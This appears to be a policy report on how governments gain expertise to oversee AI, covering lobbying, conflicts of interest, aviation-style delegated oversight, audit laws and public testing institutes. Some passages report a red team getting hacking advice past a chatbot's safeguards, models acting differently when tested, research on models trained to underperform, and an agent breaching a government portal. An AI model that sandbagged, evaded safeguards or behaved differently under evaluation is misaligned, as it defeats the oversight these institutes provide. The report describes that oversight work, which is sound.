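TechCrunch reported, using figures from the research group OpenSecrets, that 648 companies lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. Over the same period, OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Each disclosed about $3 million in federal lobbying spending for 2025. Meta spent over $24 million in 2024, but that total covers lobbying on all subjects.

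The companies also spend on elections, sometimes on opposing sides. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

None of these sums shows that a company changed a decision. More direct evidence comes from older research on other industries. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, compared more than 30 draft US rules with the final versions and almost 1,700 public comments. Agencies tended to change the rules in the direction businesses had asked for, and other commenters had less success. The businesses may have had more influence or better information, and the study cannot fully separate the two.

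### Hiring from the companies

In April 2026 the Trump administration removed Collin Burns as director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. He had held the post for four days. The reported reason was his past work at Anthropic, which the defence secretary had labelled a supply-chain risk the month before. The objection may therefore have been to that company rather than to industry experience in general.

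Burns's case still illustrates a dilemma. Somebody who has worked on frontier models knows how they fail and how a company can make test results look good. Few people have learned this anywhere else, so a government that excludes former industry staff loses much of the available knowledge. If it hires them, outsiders may doubt their findings. If Burns had stayed and CAISI had given an Anthropic model a good result, a rival could have attributed it to his loyalties, while a bad result might have looked like an attempt to prove his independence.

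The EU's scientific panel bars current employees of AI providers but accepts former ones. This prevents conflicts of interest with an expert's current employer, but not with a company she might later work for.

### Do conflict-of-interest rules work?

US law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in a matter that would affect their own finances. If an official held $2 million of shares in an AI company, and her decision to delay its next model would lower the share price by 3 per cent, the decision would cost her $60,000. Requiring her to sell the shares before she starts, known as divestment, would remove that loss, but she would still have her friendships, her convictions and any hope of going back to the company.

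The White House can also waive the rule. In 2025 it did so for David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The New York Times later reported that he had kept more than 400 investments with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said he had complied with the ethics rules.

Another remedy is recusal, or standing aside from a particular decision. For their first year, US officials should normally stay out of cases in which a former employer is a party. An agency that inspects thousands of restaurants can easily manage this. CAISI deals with only a handful of leading companies, so a director who stood aside from decisions about her former employer would miss a large part of the job, and her findings about its competitors would still affect it.

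Waiting periods stop officials from joining or lobbying for the industry straight after they leave office. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) compared American states with and without such restrictions. Commissioners in states with restrictions were less likely to take private-sector jobs afterwards, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The states may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that waiting periods reduce both moves to industry and regulators' knowledge. An AI researcher with several job offers may be even less willing than a utility commissioner to accept a waiting period.

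Simply declaring an interest is easier, but it can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

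None of these studies is about AI regulators. They support divestment and recusal as partial protection, but give little reason to think that strict ethics rules remove an agency's need for a second source of advice.

### Checking advice from an interested company

A company can have a stake in its advice and still be right. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would support mandatory incident reporting. It had obvious reasons to do so, since it had just apologised to parliament and ministers were considering penalties. But its advice was sound on this point. The tabled emails give the dates of the breach, the discovery and the notice, so anyone can work out that a 48-hour rule would have saved about four weeks.

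Officials can treat other claims the same way, by breaking them into parts and checking those that don't depend on the company's word. Suppose a company objects that keeping 50 petabytes of agent logs for a year would be ruinously expensive. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, 50,000 terabytes cost $1 million a month, or $12 million a year. That is a serious expense for a start-up but modest for a company that spends $500,000 a day searching such records. If the company's own estimate is $200 million, the official can ask what accounts for the other $188 million. The company may have a good answer, such as the cost of protecting users' private conversations.

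She can also ask a competitor. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Milgrom and Roberts showed that a decision-maker can learn the truth from biased sources if their interests conflict and she can verify what they tell her. Each then has a reason to reveal the facts that the other leaves out. AI companies disagree about regulation, as their election spending suggests. But they share an interest in low penalties and light paperwork, so if five of them call a fine excessive, she should give that little more weight than if one did. On such questions she needs a university researcher, a consumer group or a public project. Switzerland's Apertus project, for example, gave officials independent evidence against the claim that nobody could train a large model while respecting website owners' objections.

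Officials can also learn from refusals. If an official knows that a company has run a test and it will not show her the result, she can reasonably suspect that the result was bad, because a company with a good result would usually be glad to share it. The same reasoning applies to blank answers on vendors' disclosure forms. But it works only when she knows there is something to ask for. Between 11 August and 10 September, nobody at Services Australia knew that an agent had been inside the portal, so they could infer nothing from OpenAI's silence.

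## Delegated oversight: judging the assessors instead of the technology

A government that cannot check a company's claims can let someone else check them, and then supervise the checkers. American aviation has used this arrangement, known as delegated oversight, since the 1920s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design before the plane carries passengers, but it leaves most of the technical judgement to the manufacturers' own engineers.

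### Firing birds into engines

*Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) explains why, using the example of a seemingly simple test for bird strikes. Birds sometimes fly into aircraft engines, so testers run an engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. Because the FAA cannot destroy an unlimited number of engines, it wants each test to reproduce the worst likely strike and requires the bird to hit the engine at its most vulnerable point.

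Finding that point takes judgement. On most modern engines it is the front edge of a fan blade, but a heavier or faster bird may put the greatest stress on the blade's root. Experts also disagree about the test speed. The FAA chose 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft taking off or landing. Critics wanted 250, the speed limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird could make the test easier because of how the blade slices it, but the airline pilots' association doubted that. To settle this argument, an official who knows the rule would also have to know how blades of this kind break, and the people who design them know that best.

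Downer argues from such cases that technical rules need interpreting, and that interpreting them well takes a hands-on familiarity that nobody can fully write down. An airliner has far too many systems for the FAA's staff to become familiar with them all, so they instead judge whether the engineers who assess the aircraft are competent and honest. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation. It depends on interactional expertise, because officials who talk with engineers every week learn who is careful and who does work that colleagues distrust.

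Downer's claim that even unlimited money would not make regulators familiar enough with the technology is the one most open to challenge. NASA's engineers found theoretical faults in Toyota's throttle system without having designed it. Outsiders can get to know one system well if they have time and access. They cannot do this for every system in an aircraft at once, so Downer's argument supports delegating most of the work, but not all.

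### The manufacturer's engineers

The FAA calls its deputies designees. Those who certify designs typically have 15 to 20 years' experience and work on the aircraft they assess. The manufacturer pays and usually nominates them, but when Downer wrote, the FAA chose and trained them and oversaw their work.

In March 1980 the FAA had about three designees for each member of its certification staff. By 1992 it had 11, and more than 30 in some sections that dealt with the most complex systems. GAO concluded in 1993 that designees were doing between 90 and 95 per cent of the regulatory work. The FAA was supposed to keep the most important tasks, such as designing the tests. But a 1989 review found that it had delegated practically all the certification of the Boeing 747-400's flight management system, because its own staff did not know the system well enough to contribute. The FAA delegated most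 in the areas it understood least, as Downer's argument predicts, and it would have found designees' mistakes hardest to notice there.

A designee also answers to both the FAA and the manufacturer that pays her. Official inquiries have mostly dismissed concerns about this conflict of interest, on the grounds that a manufacturer wants safe aircraft as much as the FAA does. The history of the DC-10 gives this argument some support. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled their options to buy the plane, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds the argument credible but incomplete, since a manufacturer's survival may also depend on getting a new aircraft approved on time.

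### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS because the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled.

By then Boeing selected and managed the designees itself, because the FAA had authorised the company as a whole since 2009. An FAA office with just over 40 staff oversaw about 1,500 of these engineers. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

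The FAA's main gap in knowledge concerned a change to MCAS. In the original design, the software could move the horizontal part of the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of this, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the officials responsible for training, although a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

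In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that several designees knew of this and did not report it to the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the designees who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

Hiring more engineers would not alone have fixed this. An FAA engineer could easily have understood that software relying on one sensor is dangerous if the sensor fails, but only if she knew what the software did. Ending delegation would not have been enough either, because the FAA would still have depended on Boeing for the design documents. The FAA also made a poor decision with information it did have. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15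 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the FAA issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying.

The case shows that a shared interest in safety is not enough to keep designees honest. Boeing had strong reasons to avoid a crash, but a manager facing a deadline may care more about this month's approval than about an unlikely future accident. For delegation to work, designees must be able to report bad news directly to the regulator without damaging their careers.

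In December 2020 Congress changed the law so that the FAA must again approve individual designees, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that move the controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates a decision about a critical new feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react. But in 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing's arrangements still made it possible for managers to retaliate against designees, for example through their pay.

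### A long record of stable designs

The FAA's designees have a further advantage that AI assessors lack. Downer (2017) notes in *The Aviation Paradox* that a safety-critical system in an airliner has to run for an average of a billion hours before it fails. Demonstrating that in a single test would take more than 114,000 years, so engineers test parts separately and combine the results. If two parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and they fail independently, both will fail on the same flight once in 100 million flights. But the failures may not be independent, because one flock of birds can hit both engines.

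The predictions have nevertheless been about right for most airliners. Downer argues that they really rest on the service record of earlier aircraft, not on the tests. Each new airliner closely resembles earlier ones that have flown for millions of hours, and the industry has investigated their accidents and corrected the causes. Manufacturers waited decades to adopt electronic flight controls and new composite materials, until military aircraft had tried them. Concorde broke with this tradition and crashed once in about 50,000 flights, which made it roughly ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners.

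Relying on such a record can be dangerous, because when approval depends on resemblance to a trusted design, a company has a reason to describe new features as old ones. This happened with the MAX, a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1967. Airlines wanted to avoid retraining their pilots in simulators. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function would mean more certification and training work, so they proposed presenting it as an addition to an existing system, and a designee agreed.

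AI systems can build up experience quickly. If an agent completes 100 million tasks without attacking anyone's computers, its true rate of attacks is probably below 3 in 100 million, by a statistical rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of attempts when there have been no failures. But this estimate applies only to the same agent doing similar tasks. Within months the developer may replace it with one that has new tools and can get past obstacles that stopped the old one. Developers already adjust their models almost weekly, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal by the policy researcher Dean Ball.

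The developer also keeps the record of failures. A plane crash is hard to hide, but OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal came to light only because the company searched its own logs. A fraud-detection model that a benefits agency leaves unchanged for five years could build up a track record something like an airliner's, provided staff recheck its decisions. A frontier model probably cannot, so its assessors have to rely more on tests.

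### Private regulators

Ball wants private bodies to do this assessment. A government commission would license several of them to set safety standards, certify developers and audit them once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part. Those that did could not be sued in tort (the law of civil wrongs) when a customer misused their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. His case depends on four claims:

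1. Frontier AI changes too fast for one government agency to regulate it well.
2. A specialised private body can learn more about a developer than such an agency could.
3. Competition between private bodies will produce cheaper and better ways of checking safety.
4. The government can supervise these bodies without doing their technical work.

He takes much of this from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They start from a similar worry, that governments lack the expertise and speed to regulate AI directly. In their scheme, companies must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator but can switch regulators. The government sets the results regulators must achieve, and competition gives them a reason to find efficient ways to do so. That could work well for self-driving cars, since a government can count accidents.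 It would work less well for a disaster that has never happened, because lax and careful regulators would both report zero cases.

The claim about competition is the weakest, because developers may prefer the regulator that asks the fewest questions. Suppose a private body charges five developers $2 million a year each. If it fails one of them, that developer may leave and take its fee elsewhere. If it wrongly passes the developer and the commission finds out, it loses its licence and all $10 million a year. Counting only one year's income, the body does better financially by passing the developer unless the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent.

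There is good evidence that assessors report too favourably when the firms they assess choose and pay them, and that governments can reduce this problem. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. The result also may not carry over to AI, because measuring pollution is much easier than judging a language model.

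Ball's safeguard is that when a body loses its licence, its clients lose their legal protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a lax body, since another client's disaster could expose the developer to lawsuits. But if one body certified four of the five largest developers, the commission might hesitate to punish all four for what one had done. The commission would also need some technical expertise of its own to notice the laxity before a disaster.

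### What the new schemes require

In 2026 two American states passed laws on outside assessors of AI, and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House.

| Scheme | What it requires | Who picks and pays the assessor | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The state must set criteria for approving assessors by 1 January 2028, but no developer has to use one | The developer, at market rates that do not depend on the result | A state agency, which is to have procedures for ending its approval |
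| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state from 1 January 2029 | Normally the company that wants the audit | The same agency, which can investigate auditors and remove them |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028 | The developer | Apparently no licensing body, though the state can sue the developer |
| White House Accord | Companies promise internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor | Presumably the company | Nobody with power to enforce the promise |

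SB 813 is the closest to Ball's proposal. Its sponsor was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). But the final law omits his main incentive, immunity for developers that pass an audit. A court need only treat the audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim, in the text published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier version, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, would have created a state commission to write safety standards. Instead, the Government Operations Agency will set criteria for choosing assessors, drawing on outside expertise from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

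The second Californian law covers auditors' conduct. They may not audit a company if they have an interest that would impair their independence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), and anyone can report misconduct to the agency. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version only stops them from seeking or accepting one while working on the audit. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards future audit requirements.

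Illinois already requires such audits for developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must describe every significant failure to comply. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted report and send it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. If these officials see only the redacted version, they may be unable to tell whether the audit was thorough.

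The developer also influences what the auditor checks, because each company must write its own framework for managing catastrophic risk and then comply with it. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the whole act, while DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes one that covers only the section on these frameworks. On either reading, a company that sets itself a lenient threshold could pass. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered.

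The act counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Even a thorough and independent auditor in Illinois could therefore have no reason to examine a model that wrongly denied benefits to thousands of people. Downer describes a similarly narrow view of safety in aviation. The FAA thinks of a safe aircraft as one that does not crash, so campaigners have struggled to win support for smoke hoods and other equipment that would help people survive a crash.

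It is also unclear who will do the audits. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the law relies on a profession that does not yet exist. California is trying to create one, but it may come too late for the first audits, since California's criteria are due the day the Illinois requirement begins and its register is due a year later.

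Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. President Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it has no legal force. He said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press. That person could ask a company to replace a weak auditor, but could not use the Accord to force it to do so.

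### Evaluators inside the companies

In an essay earlier in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. Unlike an aircraft designee, who is an employee acting for the government, an embedded evaluator comes from another organisation and works inside the company long enough to learn how it operates.

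Embedding an assessor in a company mainly improves her access. An annual auditor sees the records that the company has prepared for her visit. An embedded assessor might hear between audits that an agent has been probing government websites, and could ask whether anyone has told the governments concerned. She would also have the regular contact with engineers that builds interactional expertise. However, she may come to share the company's outlook, which is one route to regulatory capture. She also depends on the company for her position if it can end the arrangement at any time.

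Both companies later signed the Accord, but its external auditor is a more limited check unless it has similar day-to-day access. A government that adopted the Australian inquiry's proposal to place experts inside the companies could make the pledges more useful by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a levy on the companies and giving them a legal right to report what they find. Without such terms, an evaluator who finds something embarrassing may need the company's permission to disclose it.

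### The expertise a state has to keep

Delegation reduces the number of experts a government needs, but the FAA's history suggests that the number can easily fall too low. The agency once wanted its own specialist in each of 23 technical fields, but it authorised only 11 posts and filled eight, Downer reports. In 2004 GAO examined the training records of 90 FAA certification engineers and found that 43 per cent had received little or no technical training that directly supported their certification work. Many had taken management courses instead. Judging people is partly a management skill, but an official who cannot understand the engineers will tend to trust whoever sounds confident.

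A state that delegates the assessment of AI therefore needs some officials with interactional expertise, who talk regularly to the assessors and to the developers' engineers. It also needs a few people who can repeat the technical work. Suppose an assessor has signed off 300 checks and got one in ten wrong. If the state repeats 30 of the checks, chosen at random, it has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. If each repeat takes two engineers a week, all 30 take 60 engineer-weeks, which even a small agency could manage for a few assessors. The engineers would need access to the model and the assessor's unredacted notes, so the law has to guarantee them that access.

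Repeating an assessor's checks will not reveal an issue that the assessment left out. If the FAA had rechecked the early safety analysis of MCAS, it might have found the arithmetic correct, but for a version of the software that Boeing had since changed. The FAA needed to learn of the change, either from a designee who felt free to mention it or because Boeing had a duty to report it. The state should also decide what risk is acceptable, instead of leaving that to the assessor.

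Finally, the state needs a way to keep assessments going if it stops trusting an assessor. In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the job of certifying each finished MAX as fit to fly. It could do this because it had its own inspectors. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing do the work again in alternate weeks. A state that cannot test frontier models itself could suspend a bad assessor only if it could find another, and few organisations can do such tests.

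## Public institutes that test AI models

A government can also employ its own testers to examine companies' AI. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has tested commercial face-recognition software since 2000 without seeing its code.

### Face recognition without the code

A developer sends NIST its face recognition algorithm in compiled form, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read, so the developer's method stays secret. NIST runs the algorithm on its own computers, using photographs from visa applications, border crossings and arrests. Because NIST keeps these photographs secret, the developer cannot tune the algorithm to the test. The algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a set threshold. NIST knows which pairs show the same person,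 so it can count how often the algorithm matches photographs of different people and how often it fails to match photographs of the same person.

In December 2019 NIST published results for 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, based on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. Many algorithms were more likely to wrongly match photographs of two different people if both were Asian or African American than if both were white, with error rates often 10 to 100 times higher.

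A police force with enough photographs could have found such a gap in the one product it had bought, but it could not have tested products from 99 developers. The comparison showed that the gap was avoidable, because several algorithms from Asian developers had no such large difference between Asian and white faces. A buyer who knows this can reject a vendor's claim that every product has the problem.

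NIST's face recognition tests have limits that also apply to tests of newer AI. They examine the algorithm, not the deployed system, so they miss problems such as a badly placed camera or an officer who treats every match as proof. Taking part is also voluntary, and Amazon did not submit its product for the 2019 study, although it was selling face recognition to police at the time. Chatbots are harder to test in another way, because testers often have to argue about whether an answer is dangerous, while a face match is either right or wrong.

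### The argument for public measurement

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should do this kind of work for AI in general. They said that AI kept surprising governments because officials lacked detailed and timely information about it, and that convening experts after each surprise was too slow. Researchers were already producing useful measures, such as scores on standard tests and the amount of computing used to build each new model. A government that tracked these continuously could anticipate a technology years before companies deployed it widely.

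They wanted governments to do much of the measuring themselves, although universities and firms could carry out parts of it. Officials would then choose what to measure according to the decisions they faced, and the state would gain staff who could advise other departments. If governments did nothing, the two predicted, companies would pay for measurement that suited their own commercial interests. (As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark was arguing for closer scrutiny of his own industry.)

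One part of Whittlestone and Clark's proposal is out of date. They expected governments to test what an ordinary customer could buy, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' information. A customer's access was enough to test face recognition, which was already on sale. But in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not release to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws around the world. An institute with only a customer's access could not have tested it.

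### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's government set up the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023. The institute, which is part of the science and technology department, says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

Many of its staff come from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led a governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Others come from the intelligence services. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

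The AI Security Institute pays well for the civil service. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026) gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers. At the top level, a "technical allowance" of £73,475 more than doubles the basic salary of £71,525. The allowance lets the institute compete for specialists without raising basic pay for everyone of the same rank.

The institute still cannot match the companies' pay. Many staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars to do what some call a government "tour of duty", according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Paying 100 specialists £145,000 each would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the annual budget, so the institute could probably pay somewhat more if the rules allowed. But paying them £1.5 million each would cost £150 million, more than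 twice the budget.

The institute therefore has to attract people in other ways. It offers early access to several companies' models, plenty of computing power, the freedom to publish and work that may influence the prime minister. This seems to have worked so far, but staff who join for a limited time eventually leave, and the institute then risks losing what they know, as an agency does when a visiting professor returns to their university.

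### From access to report

No law obliges a company to let UK AISI examine its models, so a test starts with an agreement. The company usually lets the testers use a model before releasing it. Some companies also share reasoning traces (the text a model generates while working towards an answer) and safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release).

How much else the companies share is unclear. The AI Security Institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches", while The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if a company explains how it tests and restrains a model but keeps its training methods secret. The testers could then measure what a model does but would often have to guess why.

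Next, the testers choose a danger and design tasks that would reveal it. They need domain knowledge to do this. A biologist, for example, can tell a harmful answer from one that only sounds harmful. Engineers then run the tasks, often with Inspect, a free program written by UK AISI and also used by other countries' institutes.

Testers have to examine every step an AI model takes, not just whether it completed the task. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how AI models are tested, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only for the booking will miss any serious mistake the agent made along the way.

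A separate group, the red team, acts as an attacker and tries to get past a model's safeguards. Its members start with ordinary questions and, if the model refuses, then use automated tools. They recently took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team told OpenAI, as it usually does with the companies whose models it tests, and the team's leader said that companies try to fix such problems and report back.

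Finally, the institute decides who may see the results. It publishes some and shares others only with certain companies and government agencies. A detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers, so some secrecy is sensible. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the work, and a member of parliament cannot easily tell whether the institute withheld a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

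A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. One UK AISI team studies this problem, partly through "auditing games", in which some researchers train certain models to perform below their ability and others try to identify them. Few customers or auditors could do such research, because it takes people who can train models as well as test them.

### What the Mythos tests added

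UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and 6 of 10 in a later round.

Until then, the public had relied mainly on Anthropic's account of how dangerous the model was. Some could reasonably have suspected the company of exaggerating to attract attention, and others of leaving out the worst results. UK AISI had no product to sell. It also gave the same test to other companies' models, so officials could compare Mythos with them. The officials learned about the seven failures as well as the three successes.

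The exact success rate is much less certain, because three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The two rounds also do not establish that Mythos improved, because two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time even if nothing had changed. This uncertainty may matter little to a defender, because an attacker whose model succeeds 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. It matters more that a real network may have defenders who notice the first attempt and stop the rest.

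UK AISI's comparisons also indicate how soon a dangerous ability will spread. In 2026 it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as private frontier models released four to seven months earlier. It reported that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays the same, a hospital has roughly half a year to prepare before a hacking ability that only a few companies control today becomes available to anyone. No single developer has an obvious reason to publish the gap for the whole industry.

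### Advising the prime minister

Whittlestone and Clark warned that a body that measures AI might fail if it was not connected to decision-makers. Britain has mostly avoided this. In November 2026, UK AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks from AI that helps to build its successors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read part of their conclusion to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

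Burnham met the condition that Collins and colleagues set for politicians when he read out the words about uncertainty. His official statement was bolder, declaring that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans for an international agreement. The institute's advice clearly reached him, although the letter alone may not have caused these decisions.

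### The American institute

The US counterpart, now in NIST, started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted it to be "industry's primary point of contact" and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, according to Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this report uses CAISI.

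CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's budget. If a tester costs $250,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for 40 testers and leave nothing for computing. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Chris Fall, who succeeded Collin Burns after Burns's removal in April 2026, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

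CAISI had working relationships with the leading companies and published assessments of their models until June 2026. President Trump then signed an executive order asking developers to submit new models for voluntary government review. While agencies were carrying out the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing. This account comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

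CAISI continued to test models and advise agencies after it stopped publishing, so the federal government may not have lost any knowledge. But outsiders, such as a state agency choosing a language model or a university researcher checking CAISI's methods, can no longer read its new results. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and by November CAISI had still not resumed publishing.

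### Closer to the White House

That autumn, officials asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political staff could soften a finding to please the industry or delay one that contradicts the president. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also objected to treating AI safety mainly as a national security issue. He thinks this invites secrecy and draws attention away from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

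There is a reasonable case for tying the testing office more closely to the White House. An office with the president's attention may get more money than a small one inside a standards institute, which can easily go unnoticed. Companies may also cooperate more, since few want to refuse the White House. If a tester finds that a model could help someone attack the power grid, she needs to reach a person who can act that day, and the defence may depend on secret intelligence that a civilian agency does not normally receive.

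Britain's experience supports part of this case. UK AISI advertises its "direct lines" to the prime minister's office, and one of its senior staff works for the prime minister. But it publishes much of its research, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if ministers misuse the institute. CAISI has lost that protection, and its staff are now moving closer to the president. The White House could get the benefits of this closeness with less risk if it let CAISI publish a summary of every test, with the dangerous details removed, and gave CAISI's director a fixed term.

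### The European AI Office

The European AI Office has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, including technologists, lawyers and economists. Only one of its units specialises in AI safety, and in 2025 the Office invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with assessing risky models.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It usually starts with an information request, which must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the documents required and set a deadline. A company that sends incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

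If the documents are not enough, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

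The office's power to demand source code is useful only if its staff know what to look for, and it competes with UK AISI for the same few specialists. The law also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so the office may find it harder to examine models that companies use only internally.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expertise** | Over 100 technical staff, many from AI companies | A small team on about $10 million a year | A larger staff with many other duties, plus hired experts |
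| **Access** | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, often before release | Can demand documents, the model and its code |
| **Authority** | Can advise companies and ministers | Can advise companies and agencies | Can require changes and fine companies |

If UK AISI finds a serious fault a week before a model's release, it can only ask the company to wait. The EU AI Office could order changes once the model was on the market, but it might not have found the fault. Britain could give AISI binding powers by passing a law. Hiring and keeping people who can find such faults, as the EU would have to do, usually takes longer.

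### How many testers are enough?

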